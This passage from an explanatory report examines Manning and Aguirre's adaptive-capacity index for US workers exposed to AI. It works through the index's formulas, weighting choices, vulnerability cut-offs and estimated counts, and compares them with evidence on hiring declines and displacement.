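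With that fix, a median of $0 becomes 0, $100 becomes 4.6 and $10,000 becomes 9.2. Oddly, the step from nothing to $100 therefore counts as much as the step from $100 to $10,000, although $100 would barely cover a week's groceries. Some low-paid occupations could plausibly have medians near zero, since nearly half of the job losers in Chetty's older data had no liquid wealth.

**Skill transferability.** The starting point is how important O\*NET rates each skill and work activity in each occupation. The researchers turn each rating into a percentile, so 0.9 means that the skill matters more in this occupation than in the jobs of about 90% of workers. Without this step, skills that nearly every job requires would dominate the comparison. They then calculate the cosine similarity between occupation *i* and every other occupation *j*, and average the results:

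$$T_i = \frac{\sum_j \text{jobs}_j \times \text{similarity}_{ij} \times (1 + g_j)}{\sum_j \text{jobs}_j \times (1 + g_j)}$$

Here *g* is the occupation's projected growth over the decade, so similarity to a large or growing occupation counts for more. The growth term usually makes little difference. Suppose, for example, there are only two possible destinations, with a million jobs each. One has a similarity of 0.9 and will shrink by 10%, and the other has a similarity of 0.6 and will grow by 20%. Transferability is 0.73 with the growth term and 0.75 without it.

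Cosine similarity does not measure the overall level of skill, so an occupation at the 20th percentile on every skill gets the same transferability as one at the 80th.

**Local job density.** For each metropolitan area or smaller town with its surrounding counties, the researchers divide the total number of jobs by the land area and take the logarithm. They then average over the places where people in the occupation work:

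$$\text{density}_x = \sum_i \frac{\text{jobs}_{ix}}{\text{jobs}_x} \times \log\left(\frac{\text{all jobs}_i}{\text{area}_i}\right)$$

Here *x* is the occupation and *i* is the area. If 60% of an occupation's workers are in an area with 500 jobs per square mile and 40% are in one with 50, the average log density is 0.6 × 6.21 + 0.4 × 3.91 = 5.29, which corresponds to about 200 jobs per square mile. A plain average would give 320. The logarithm keeps a few very dense cities from dominating the result. Rural jobs outside these areas aren't counted, so the measure probably overstates density for occupations with many rural workers.

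**Age.** This is the share of the occupation's workers who are 55 or over. A higher share lowers the score.

### From raw values to a rank

The components are in different units, so the researchers put them on a common scale before averaging. They first limit the effect of extreme values by winsorizing each component. Anything below the 1st percentile becomes equal to the 1st percentile, and anything above the 99th becomes equal to the 99th. Next they turn each value into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations above or below the average:

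$$z = \frac{\text{value} - \text{average}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

They flip the sign of the z-score for age, average the four z-scores, and rank the occupations by the result. Large occupations count for more than small ones at every stage except the averaging of the four z-scores.

In this invented example, the economy has only three occupations, each with a million workers:

| | Records clerk | Lab technician | Tax adviser |
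|---|---|---|---|
| Median net liquid wealth | $2,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Skill transferability | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Jobs per square mile | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Workers aged 55 or over | 25% | 15% | 35% |

The logarithms of the savings figures are 7.60, 9.21 and 10.82. Their average is 9.21 and their standard deviation is 1.31, so the clerks' z-score is (7.60 − 9.21) / 1.31, or about −1.22. The other z-scores work the same way (with only three occupations, the example skips the trimming):

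| | Records clerk | Lab technician | Tax adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | −1.22 | 0 | +1.22 |
| Transferability | −1.22 | +1.22 | 0 |
| Density | −0.71 | −0.71 | +1.41 |
| Age, sign flipped | 0 | +1.22 | −1.22 |
| Average of the four | −0.79 | +0.44 | +0.35 |
| **Score** | **0** | **0.67** | **0.33** |
| Average if savings count double | −0.88 | +0.35 | +0.53 |
| **Score if savings count double** | **0** | **0.33** | **0.67** |

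The averages use unrounded z-scores. An occupation's score is the share of workers in lower-ranked occupations. Technicians rank first when the four components count equally, because they are young and their skills are widely usable. Advisers rank first if savings count twice as much as each of the other components. Clerks rank last either way, because they are below average on three components and average on the fourth.

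The example also shows that ranking discards the size of the gaps between occupations. The technicians' average is only 0.08 higher than the advisers', while the advisers' average is 1.14 higher than the clerks'. Both gaps become 0.33 in the final score.

A score of 0.2 therefore means that about 20% of American workers are in occupations with a lower average. It doesn't measure how many dollars a displaced worker would lose. People in an occupation that scores 0.4 don't necessarily do twice as well after a layoff as people in one that scores 0.2, and may do hardly any better. The score is also purely relative, so if every household's savings doubled, displaced workers would be much better protected, but almost no occupation's score would change.

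The scores rank occupations, not individual workers. Manning and Aguirre therefore slightly overstate what a score of 0.75 means when they say that the average worker in the occupation has more adaptive capacity than 75% of US workers.

### How much should each component count?

The researchers weight the components equally because this is simple and transparent. They take no position on how much each one contributes to the cost of displacement, and they acknowledge that the contributions may differ.

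Weighting the components equally is still a judgment about their relative importance. A z-score measures how far an occupation is from the average, so one standard deviation of density counts as much as one standard deviation of savings, even if one helps displaced workers more than the other. Averaging also lets a strength in one component offset a weakness in another. For example, high savings can make up for skills that no other employer wants, which may be reasonable for a worker close to retirement but less so for a 35-year-old.

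The choice of weights affects the paper's main result, which is that occupations more exposed to AI tend to have higher adaptive capacity. The correlation between the two is 0.502. The paper also gives each component's correlation with exposure: 0.591 for savings, 0.426 for density, 0.227 for transferability and 0.152 for the share of older workers. These figures, together with the correlations between the components, are enough to reproduce the main result:

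$$r \approx \frac{0.591 + 0.426 + 0.227 - 0.152}{\sqrt{4 + 2 \times 0.388}} \approx 0.50$$

The top adds up the components' correlations with exposure, with a minus sign for age because the index counts older workers as a disadvantage. The bottom is the standard deviation of the sum of the four z-scores, and 0.388 is the total of the six correlations between pairs of components, again after flipping age. The same formula gives a good approximation for other weights:

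| Weights | Approximate correlation with AI exposure |
|---|---|
| All four equal | 0.50 |
| Savings count double | 0.57 |
| Without savings | 0.30 |
| Without density | 0.38 |
| Without transferability | 0.50 |
| Without age | 0.57 |

The correlation stays positive whichever component is left out, but its strength depends on savings, which make up more than half of the numerator. Leaving out transferability doesn't change the correlation, even though how well skills carry over is central to most explanations of why displaced workers lose pay.

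This matters because, of the index's components, savings have the weakest evidence for predicting later earnings. According to Manning and colleagues, the index focuses on workers' ability to find new jobs and their earnings afterwards, and does not cover every welfare cost of displacement. Savings clearly help households keep up their spending, but there is little evidence that they lead to better-paid jobs. They should probably count for less than a quarter of the index if the aim is to predict earnings, and for more if the aim is to predict hardship between jobs. Lowering the weight would make AI-exposed workers look less well protected than they do in the published index, and raising it would make them look better protected.

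Economists have suggested several ways of choosing the weights, including principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of components that varies most between occupations. Manning and Aguirre test this method in their online appendix. Papanikolaou objects that it bases the weights on how the components vary together, which has nothing to do with how well they protect displaced workers.

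In occupations with more older workers, workers also tend to have more savings and more transferable skills, and to be in denser areas. The published correlations among these four measures are all positive, though those with age are modest. This suggests that an ordinary first principal component would count an older workforce as an advantage, which contradicts the reason for including age. A researcher could fix the sign by hand, but would then be relying on the displacement research rather than the method.

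Another option is to ask experts. Manning and Aguirre mention Delphi techniques, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. This would add knowledge that no dataset contains, but the answers would depend on whom the researchers asked, and experts could share mistaken assumptions about AI.

Papanikolaou would rather base the weights on evidence about displaced workers. Manning and Aguirre agree that this could work for some components, and point to causal forests like the one Athey and colleagues used in Sweden. But that forest had no data on savings, and its weights for age and density would reflect Swedish closures. Weights estimated from American data on displaced workers would still be an improvement, if the data allowed it. Until such estimates exist, equal weights are a reasonable default, as long as readers don't mistake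 them for a finding.

### Housing and age

In comments on a September 2025 draft, Papanikolaou calls it reasonable to leave out housing, which can also make it harder to move for work. But he points out that a home is the main form of saving for many households, and suggests calculating a second version of the index that includes home equity.

The January 2026 paper still leaves out home equity, and its main text does not list it among the alternatives. Adding home equity would probably raise the scores of occupations with many older workers, who have had more time to pay off a mortgage. It would also make the savings component a worse indicator of how long someone can afford to search for work.

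The published measure may also include more than cash, since the researchers don't mention subtracting retirement accounts from total wealth. If those accounts are included, a worker with $80,000 in a retirement plan and $500 in the bank would look well prepared for a layoff, even though retirement money is costly to withdraw before about age 60.

Counting workers aged 55 or over can't account for Papanikolaou's point that younger workers have more of their wealth in future earnings. It also gives the same result for a workforce of 54-year-olds as for one of 25-year-olds.

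How much age matters may depend on what AI does to a job. Manning and Aguirre report that in the patent study by Kogan and colleagues, technology that raised demand for an occupation had almost no effect on younger workers' earnings, but older workers did worse by 1.7 percentage points. Technology that replaced routine work hurt workers of all ages, and Papanikolaou notes that the effects did not vary systematically with age. If AI mostly replaces workers as that technology did, the age component could carry too much weight. It would be easier to defend if AI mostly changes the skills a job requires.

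Manning and Aguirre also tried versions of the measure that include the share of workers under 25. This makes sense if the cost of job loss is highest for the youngest and oldest workers, as Bartal and colleagues argue. But that pattern concerns people who lose a steady job, and many workers under 25 are students or have only just started work. A high share of young workers may simply mean that an occupation has many temporary jobs.

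Age and savings can also offset each other in the index, because workers in older occupations tend to have more savings, which raise the score, while their age lowers it. An occupation with an average score may therefore have average workers, or it may have well-off older workers who would struggle to find another job but could afford to retire. Displaced workers who need retraining could easily get the same score as those who need income until their pension starts.

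### Missing skill ratings

About 15% of the occupations lack O\*NET skill ratings. The researchers fill the gaps with k-nearest neighbours, a method that finds the most similar occupations and estimates the missing ratings from theirs. For example, if the three closest occupations rate the importance of writing at 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8, a simple version of the method would assign a rating of 3.4.

Estimating about fifty occupations by averaging their neighbours is better than dropping them, but the averages tend to be less extreme than real occupations' values. Jobs with unusual skills are likely to have low transferability, so the method could make some specialised workers look more adaptable than they are.

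An error in estimating transferability has a limited effect on the overall score because transferability is only one of four components. If the estimate for an occupation is one standard deviation too high, its average z-score rises by 0.25. Based on the published correlations, the averages have a standard deviation of about 0.55. If they followed a bell curve, an occupation in the middle of the ranking would move up by roughly 17 percentile points. An error that large should be uncommon, but it could move an occupation from the bottom quarter of the ranking to well above it.

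### Differences between workers in the same occupation

An occupation's average can be a poor guide to any one worker in it. Manning and colleagues give the example of computer network architects, who score near the top of the index. A 30-year-old in San Francisco with experience in several industries is probably much better able to cope with losing the job than a 56-year-old who has spent their whole career at one small firm in a smaller market, yet both get the same score.

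The index also can't show whether the same people have several disadvantages. Imagine two occupations where half the workers are over 55 and half have almost no savings. In the first, the older workers have the savings, so everyone has at least one advantage. In the second, the older workers are the ones without savings, and many could be in serious trouble after a layoff. If their medians match, the index treats the two occupations as identical, because it takes age from one survey and savings from another.

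Surveys that record several of these characteristics for the same people could partly solve this. Manning and Aguirre suggest that future research use individual data to identify vulnerable groups more precisely. For now, the index is better suited to choosing which occupations to study or monitor than which laid-off workers to help. An agency that used it to decide who gets support would turn away the 56-year-old network architect and might accept a well-off young secretary in a city with many job openings.

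### Do other versions of the index agree?

In their online appendix, Manning and Aguirre recalculate the index using different measures of transferability and age, and different ways of scaling and combining the components. They also recalculate it without density and test measures of how routine the work is. They report that exposure and adaptive capacity remain positively correlated, and that the vulnerable workers are still mostly in clerical rather than professional jobs.

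Manning and colleagues caution that results for individual occupations are more sensitive to the method than the overall correlation is. In the three-occupation example, doubling one weight reversed the order of technicians and advisers, though clerks stayed in last place. A difference of a few points between two occupations is therefore not good evidence that workers in one are better placed than workers in the other.

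The software project *An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability* (2026) rebuilt the index using public data on jobs and land area instead of Lightcast's proprietary figures. It covers 388 occupations with 95.6% of the workforce and finds a correlation of 0.474 between exposure and adaptive capacity, close to the original 0.502. A coding error or a quirk in the Lightcast data is therefore unlikely to explain the main result. Because the rebuilt index uses the same four components, it doesn't independently test how well they measure adaptability.

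### Why there are two counts of vulnerable workers

Manning and Aguirre have published two sets of results under the same title. An occupation counts as vulnerable if it is in the top quarter for AI exposure and the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. In the working paper, Manning and Aguirre count 6.1 million workers in such occupations, while in the abstract of their book chapter, Manning and Aguirre count 3.3 million:

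| | Book chapter | Working paper |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 300 | 356 |
| Share of US workforce covered | 91.9% | 95.9% |
| Workers in the most exposed quarter | 34.7 million | 37.1 million |
| Of these, in occupations with above-median capacity | 23.9 million (69%) | 26.5 million (71%) |
| Of these, in vulnerable occupations | 3.3 million (10%) | 6.1 million (16%) |

The research was already under way in March 2025, when Manning (2025) used it to map vulnerable workers in a policy submission. The NBER, the American economics organisation that issued the working paper, lists it among the papers for a Stanford workshop that September. The working paper, dated 9 January 2026, came before the book chapter, which its NBER page describes as forthcoming. The publisher scheduled the book, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), edited by Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and Korinek, for 21 September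 2026.

It is less clear which calculation is newer. Authors often finish a chapter many months before the book comes out, so the results for 300 occupations could be older than the working paper. The working paper pools three years of SIPP data to increase its samples. If the book chapter used fewer years, fewer occupations would have met the 15-person minimum. But the chapter could also be newer and have dropped occupations with weak samples under stricter data requirements. Neither abstract explains the difference.

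The 56 extra occupations probably don't account for most of the difference. They would add about 4% of the workforce, or some 6 million people, and nearly half of those would have to be vulnerable to raise the count by 2.8 million. More likely, one or more large occupations moved across a cut-off. In the working paper, the 2.5 million general office clerks score 0.22, just below the 0.25 cut-off for low adaptive capacity. If a small change in the data had raised their score to 0.26, the count would have fallen from 6.1 million to 3.6 million without any change in the clerks' savings or job prospects.

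Two other occupations, with 1.3 million workers combined, score 0.23 and 0.24. About 3.8 million of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers are within three points of the cut-off. The working paper's figures are better to use because it describes its data and formulas in detail, but its count of vulnerable workers could easily be off by millions. The share of highly exposed workers with above-median capacity varies much less, from 69% in one version to 71% in the other.

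## Which workers are both exposed to AI and poorly placed to move?

Americans in the jobs most exposed to AI have more adaptive capacity on average than other workers, consistent with the correlation of 0.50 between exposure and capacity. Manning and Aguirre place 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity, 6.1 million are in vulnerable occupations, and the other 4.5 million fall in between.

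If exposure to AI and adaptive capacity were unrelated, about 18.6 million of these highly exposed workers would have above-median capacity and 9.3 million would be in the bottom quarter. As a group they do clearly better than that, but there are many exceptions, mostly in office support jobs.

### Clerks and analysts

| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 50% | 0.22 | 2.5 million |
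| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 59% | 0.14 | 1.7 million |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 0.99 | 341,000 |
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 1.00 | 111,000 |

Secretaries here exclude legal, medical and executive secretaries. Office clerks and financial analysts have the same exposure but differ widely in capacity. Broad occupational groups show a similar split. Administrative support jobs, with 17.8 million workers, have the highest average exposure of any major group (0.53) and an average capacity of 0.36. The 56.9 million managers and professionals average 0.40 on exposure and 0.73 on capacity.

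Accountants, computer programmers and financial advisers are well paid and have plenty of savings. They still rank only in the middle of the highly exposed occupations for adaptive capacity, because their skills are more specialised or they tend to be older.

The 6.1 million are also a small part of the about 36 million workers in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. The other roughly 30 million work in jobs less exposed to AI, but a layoff for any other reason could hurt them just as badly.

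### How much of the pattern comes from savings

An occupation's exposure to AI has a correlation of 0.59 with savings and 0.43 with local job density, but only 0.23 with skill transferability. Exposure and transferability could be related only because both go with savings, since occupations with more transferable skills also tend to have more savings (a correlation of 0.36).

A partial correlation can check this by estimating how exposure (*E*) and transferability (*T*) are related among occupations with the same savings (*W*). The published correlations are enough to calculate it:

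$$r_{ET\cdot W} = \frac{r_{ET}-r_{EW}\,r_{TW}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{EW}^2)(1-r_{TW}^2)}} = \frac{0.227-0.591\times 0.360}{\sqrt{(1-0.591^2)(1-0.360^2)}} \approx 0.02$$

Among occupations with similar savings, skill transferability is essentially unrelated to AI exposure. The same calculation for density gives 0.29, so exposed workers tend to live near more jobs even after accounting for savings.

This makes the overall result less reassuring. Manning and colleagues write that the most exposed workers have characteristics that help them find new jobs quickly and limit their earnings losses. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of exposure measures, describes these workers as financially secure, skilled and well-networked. The index best supports the claim that they are financially secure. It contains no data on professional networks, and exposure is only weakly linked to transferable skills. Most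 highly exposed workers can probably afford a longer job search than other people, but the index gives little reason to expect that more employers could use their skills.

### The ten occupations behind the 6.1 million

Manning and Aguirre list the 15 highly exposed occupations with the lowest adaptive capacity. The first ten are below the 0.25 cut-off and account for all 6.1 million workers. The last column is calculated from the published figures using their vulnerability formula, explained below.

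| Occupation | Exposure | Capacity | Workers | Vulnerability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door-to-door sales workers and street vendors | 50% | 0.03 | 5,000 | 0.70 |
| Court, municipal and license clerks | 58% | 0.11 | 170,000 | 0.72 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 59% | 0.14 | 1.7 million | 0.71 |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 50% | 0.15 | 157,000 | 0.65 |
| Property appraisers and assessors | 50% | 0.15 | 59,000 | 0.65 |
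| Tax examiners and collectors | 62% | 0.18 | 54,000 | 0.71 |
| Eligibility interviewers, government programs | 59% | 0.18 | 156,000 | 0.70 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 0.22 | 2.5 million | 0.62 |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 0.23 | 831,000 | 0.69 |
| Insurance sales agents | 53% | 0.24 | 469,000 | 0.63 |
| *Cut-off at 0.25* | | | | |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 0.29 | 53,000 | 0.76 |
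| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 0.30 | 965,000 | 0.64 |
| Insurance claims clerks | 54% | 0.30 | 229,000 | 0.61 |
| Tax preparers | 62% | 0.30 | 74,000 | 0.66 |
| Legal secretaries | 75% | 0.37 | 155,000 | 0.69 |

General office clerks and secretaries make up 4.2 million of the total, or 69%. Adding medical secretaries brings the share to 82%, so the total depends mostly on where these three occupations rank.

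It also depends on the cut-off, which is a convention. Nobody has shown that losses suddenly get worse below the 25th percentile.

| Capacity counts as low if the score is below | Highly exposed workers with low capacity |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.3 million |
| 0.25 (the published definition) | 6.1 million |
| 0.31 | 7.4 million |
| 0.50 | 10.6 million |

Insurance sales agents, with an adaptive capacity score of 0.24, count as vulnerable. Interpreters score 0.29 and are not counted, even though their exposure to AI is 82%, compared with 53% for the agents. Insurance claims clerks also miss the cut-off, so the 6.1 million vulnerable workers would not include the claims processor from the earlier examples. Manning and colleagues list receptionists among the largest occupations of exposed workers who may struggle to adapt, but the paper's definition excludes them from the total too.

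The number of workers in this group also depends heavily on the exposure cut-off. The most exposed quarter begins at 46%. If the cut-off were 55%, general office clerks, insurance sales agents and three smaller occupations would drop out, leaving 2.9 million workers.

### Scoring vulnerability without a cut-off

Manning and Aguirre also combine exposure and capacity into a continuous score, which they use to shade the points on a chart:

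$$\text{vulnerability} = \sqrt{(1-\text{adaptive capacity})\times\text{exposure}}$$

For secretaries and for interpreters, this gives

$$\sqrt{(1-0.14)\times 0.59}\approx 0.71 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{(1-0.29)\times 0.82}\approx 0.76$$

Interpreters have more adaptive capacity than secretaries, but they are so much more exposed that their vulnerability score is higher. Their score is the highest in the table, and an occupation outside the table would need an exposure above 92% to exceed it. Four of the five occupations that miss the cut-off also score higher than general office clerks, the largest occupation that counts as vulnerable.

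The continuous score is fairer to occupations near the cut-off, but it has two problems. Web and digital interface designers score about zero despite an exposure of 68%, because the score multiplies exposure by a term based on rank and they are at the top of the capacity ranking. They would still lose something if AI took their jobs. The score also ignores the size of each occupation, although there are about 32 secretaries for every interpreter.

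### Why most of the vulnerable workers are women

Manning and colleagues estimate from Lightcast data that about 86% of the 6.1 million workers, or about 5.2 million, are women. The index does not take sex into account, so the high share mostly reflects the number of women who work as secretaries and office clerks.

*When AI Enters the Workplace, Who Faces Greater Risks?* (Cerquitelli, 2026) found that in occupations that employ mostly men, exposure to AI is generally highest in skilled, well-paid work. In occupations that employ mostly women, exposure is about as high in low-paid jobs as in well-paid ones. Exposed men are therefore more likely than exposed women to have jobs that pay enough to build savings.

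Women are often concentrated in clerical work elsewhere too. Largely for this reason, a March 2026 International Labour Organization brief found that women were at greater risk than men from generative AI in 88% of the countries it covered, according to Women's Agenda's *AI could unwind our women's workforce participation rate*. In the United States, women's employment has already grown more slowly than men's in exposed occupations (Smith, 2026, *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*). The gap is almost entirely among people without a four-year degree (Adkins, 2026, *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*).

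### College towns and state capitals

Manning and Aguirre calculated the share of workers in vulnerable occupations for 927 metropolitan areas and smaller towns. It ranges from 2.4% to 6.9% and averages 3.9%. The highest shares are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma; state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and Frankfort, Kentucky; and small towns in New Mexico and Oklahoma. Technology centres have low shares, including 2.9% in San Jose and 3.1% in Seattle.

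Mark Muro, one of the Brookings researchers, said in Route Fifty's *Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds* that administrative work makes up much of universities and state governments. But he added that most vulnerable workers are in big metropolitan areas. For example, a town with 20,000 workers and the maximum share of 6.9% would have 1,380 people in vulnerable occupations, while a city with a million workers and San Jose's share of 2.9% would have 29,000.

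The share of workers who are both exposed to AI and poorly placed to move varies little from place to place. In 90% of areas, it is between 3.1% and 5.2%. A programme that helped only the towns with the highest shares would therefore miss nearly everyone it was meant for.

The range is narrow partly because the researchers applied each occupation's national score to the mix of jobs in each area. A secretary in Laramie therefore counts the same as one in San Jose, even if she has far fewer employers to choose from. The map shows where vulnerable occupations are common but doesn't measure how hard it would be for a displaced worker there to find another job. If secretaries in small towns do have fewer alternatives, as research on local labour markets suggests, the real differences between places are probably larger than the map shows.

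### Comparable measures outside the United States

Few measures outside the United States combine AI exposure with workers' ability to move. The closest is the *UK AI Job Vulnerability Dashboard*, an individual's project that adapts Manning and Aguirre's method to 368 British occupations. It matches American exposure scores to British jobs, mostly by title. Its adaptability index gives equal weight to regional job density, the share of workers aged 55 or over, and the occupation's official skill level (1 to 4).

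The dashboard has no data on savings, the component most closely related to exposure in the American index. Skill level is also a poor substitute for transferability. A surgeon is at the top skill level but could use few surgical skills in another occupation. Exposed jobs also tend to require more education, so treating education as adaptability makes exposed workers look more adaptable and partly reproduces the American result in the British measure by construction.

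The dashboard also defines high vulnerability more loosely, as any score above 0.5 on the square-root formula. All 15 American occupations in the table above would qualify, including the five that Manning and Aguirre leave out. The dashboard's results are therefore not a good check on the American count.

Official bodies more often combine exposure with complementarity, which is how likely AI is to assist people in a job instead of replacing them. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* uses an International Monetary Fund measure of complementarity based on the social and physical context of the work. By this measure, about half of exposed British workers are in jobs with high complementarity. Statistics Canada cites research with a similar result, and a Government of Canada article on cultural industries uses an index of this type to sort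 occupations into three groups. Goodger and Valetto's *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* compares exposure and complementarity by sex, education, age and income.

Complementarity helps predict whether AI will replace a worker, such as a medical secretary, regardless of her savings. Adaptive capacity concerns what happens to her if it does. A country could first use complementarity to judge which jobs are likely to go, then use adaptive capacity to find the workers who would need the most help.

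Australia published its first national report on AI and employment in June 2026. Nearly 70% of workers in the group of occupations least exposed to AI are men, according to Global Government Forum's *Australian government report warns women and graduates most at risk*.

Advanced economies are more exposed to AI than emerging ones but also better prepared to benefit from it, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). This resembles the American pattern, but a country's readiness to benefit from AI is weak evidence of how its displaced clerks would manage.

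An index for Europe might need to give savings less weight. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) describes a study in which plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans. Wealth protected the Americans but made no detectable difference in Europe, where public safety nets are stronger. Savings still matter there, as the Danish spending data show. But if they matter less in Europe, high savings among exposed workers are weaker evidence that those workers would cope.

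## Do these measures predict lasting displacement?

Manning and Aguirre's count of vulnerable workers combines a prediction of who might lose a job to AI (exposure) with a prediction of who would then suffer a lasting loss (adaptive capacity). They claim to measure only the second, and the Brookings review likewise describes them as asking who would adapt if faced with job losses. Either prediction could be wrong even if the other is right. Secretaries' low adaptive capacity matters much less if firms keep them. If firms dismiss network architects instead, many people outside the count could lose their jobs, but most of them might recover.

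### Why exposed workers may keep their jobs

Papanikolaou's main comment on the study is that workers can be exposed to AI without being displaced. He compares the automatic telephone exchange, which took over an operator's whole job and put operators out of work, with a tool that gives economists more time for research by handling their expense reports. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) use the same two cases and add that automating one task can raise productivity enough to increase demand for workers in other occupations.

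The usual exposure score can't distinguish these cases, because it only averages the scores of a job's tasks (1, 0.5 or 0 each). Here are two invented jobs with ten tasks each:

| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks scoring 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Tasks scoring 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Tasks scoring 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Exposure (average score) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the task scores | 0 | 0.25 |

Both jobs have an exposure of 0.5. But AI affects everything that people in job A do, while people in job B have five unaffected tasks they can spend more time on. If job B is claims processing, AI might read the routine forms while the processors deal with disputed claims. The processors keep their jobs only if there are enough disputed claims to fill their time.

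In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) modeled this process and tested the model. In the model, a firm's demand for an occupation falls as the average exposure of the occupation's tasks rises, but it falls less when that exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. They measured each task's exposure from 2010 to 2023, using AI developers' CVs to see what firms were building and O\*NET to see which tasks it resembled.

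Firms that adopt AI tend to be large and productive, so they might have hired more people anyway. To account for this, Hampole and colleagues used firms' historical links with the universities where they recruit. They reasoned that these links can make it easier to hire AI specialists without otherwise affecting how many clerks a firm needs today. The results matched both predictions of the model. AI replaced a good deal of labour in individual tasks, but the overall effect on employment was modest because firms that adopted AI grew. Well-paid occupations had the highest exposure, and relative demand for them rose slightly.

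Most of the AI in that study predates today's models. A system that only classifies images or predicts sales affects a few tasks in a job, but a current language model can help with most of what an office clerk does. Exposure has probably become less concentrated since then, which would make the telephone operators a better guide than the economists for some clerical jobs. The study is still good evidence that an average exposure score cannot by itself predict how many jobs will disappear.

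The prediction can also fail in the other direction, because people can lose their jobs in a growing occupation. In the patent research by Kogan and colleagues, technology that increased demand for an occupation still lowered the earnings of many people already in it. Papanikolaou suggests that AI could do the same if the new tasks it creates require skills that current workers lack.

### Fewer hires, not more layoffs

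*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed recent figures on employment in exposed jobs. It uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at American firms that use the payroll company ADP, and divides occupations into fifths by the same exposure score that Manning and Aguirre use.

They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. If it had grown equally in both groups, employment of young people in exposed jobs would have been higher by the amount that gives the study's headline figure:

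$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx 0.19$$

Young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. More experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap came from firms hiring less, not from more workers leaving. Separation rates, which include both quits and layoffs, fell for young workers after 2022, and they fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure.

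Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims processors, 15 leave each year, and it normally hires 15 replacements. If AI lets it hire only 5, it has 90 processors after a year and has laid off nobody. The ten people it would otherwise have hired have to look elsewhere. They didn't lose a job, so they don't appear in any survey of displaced workers, and an index of how well workers cope with displacement doesn't apply to them. Age also affects the risks from reduced hiring and layoffs differently. Younger people have had more trouble getting into jobs exposed to AI, while older people would probably lose more if they were laid off from one.

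The decline was also concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does tasks for people, rather than helping people do them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguished the two using records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with an automation score one standard deviation higher. Among workers over 40, growth was slightly faster in occupations with higher assistance scores. How people use AI in a job may therefore predict employment better than exposure alone.

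It is less certain that AI caused the gap. The Brookings review cites research by Iscenko and Millet which found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT, and attributed this to rising interest rates. It also cites a study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag in which unemployment rose less in more exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths after adjusting for other features of the occupations:

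| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but adjusting for education halves it, and the remaining gap is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Young graduates might be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI might be affecting the very jobs that graduates do, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities. They also report that the gap is smaller in national surveys, and they describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused.

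The main sample could also miss some displacement because it includes only firms that remained in the data throughout, which excludes anyone whose employer went out of business. The broad employment pattern holds when the researchers let firms enter and leave the sample, but separation rates at surviving firms are not a full count of lost jobs. The researchers also cite suggestive evidence from Hyman and colleagues that AI-exposed graduates in California had higher layoff rates.

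Earlier technologies usually did more to increase departures than to reduce hiring. Goldman Sachs economists studied 25 occupations that technology had hit especially hard, including payroll clerks, bookkeepers and travel agents. Employment in these occupations fell by an average of 25% in five years, according to 赵's Chinese-language article *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*. Annual separation rates rose in 19 of the occupations, by an average of 3.8 percentage points, while hiring rates fell in 13, by an average of 0.7 points.

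Goldman chose these occupations because technology had hurt them so much, so their experience is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. Still, it is a reason not to assume that AI will keep affecting workers mainly through hiring. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman expects a "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last for another year. If so, exposure may continue to predict who struggles to get hired better than who gets laid off.

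### How workers displaced by earlier technologies fared

Two other Goldman studies of people who lost jobs come closer to testing what adaptive capacity is meant to predict. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes one of them, a study of more than 20,000 Americans that Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels published in April 2026. They used the National Longitudinal Surveys, which follow the same people for decades, and covered one group born in the 1950s and 1960s and another born in the 1980s. They identified the occupations in which technology had reduced employment most in each decade since 1980, then compared people displaced from those occupations with other displaced workers and with people who had never been displaced.

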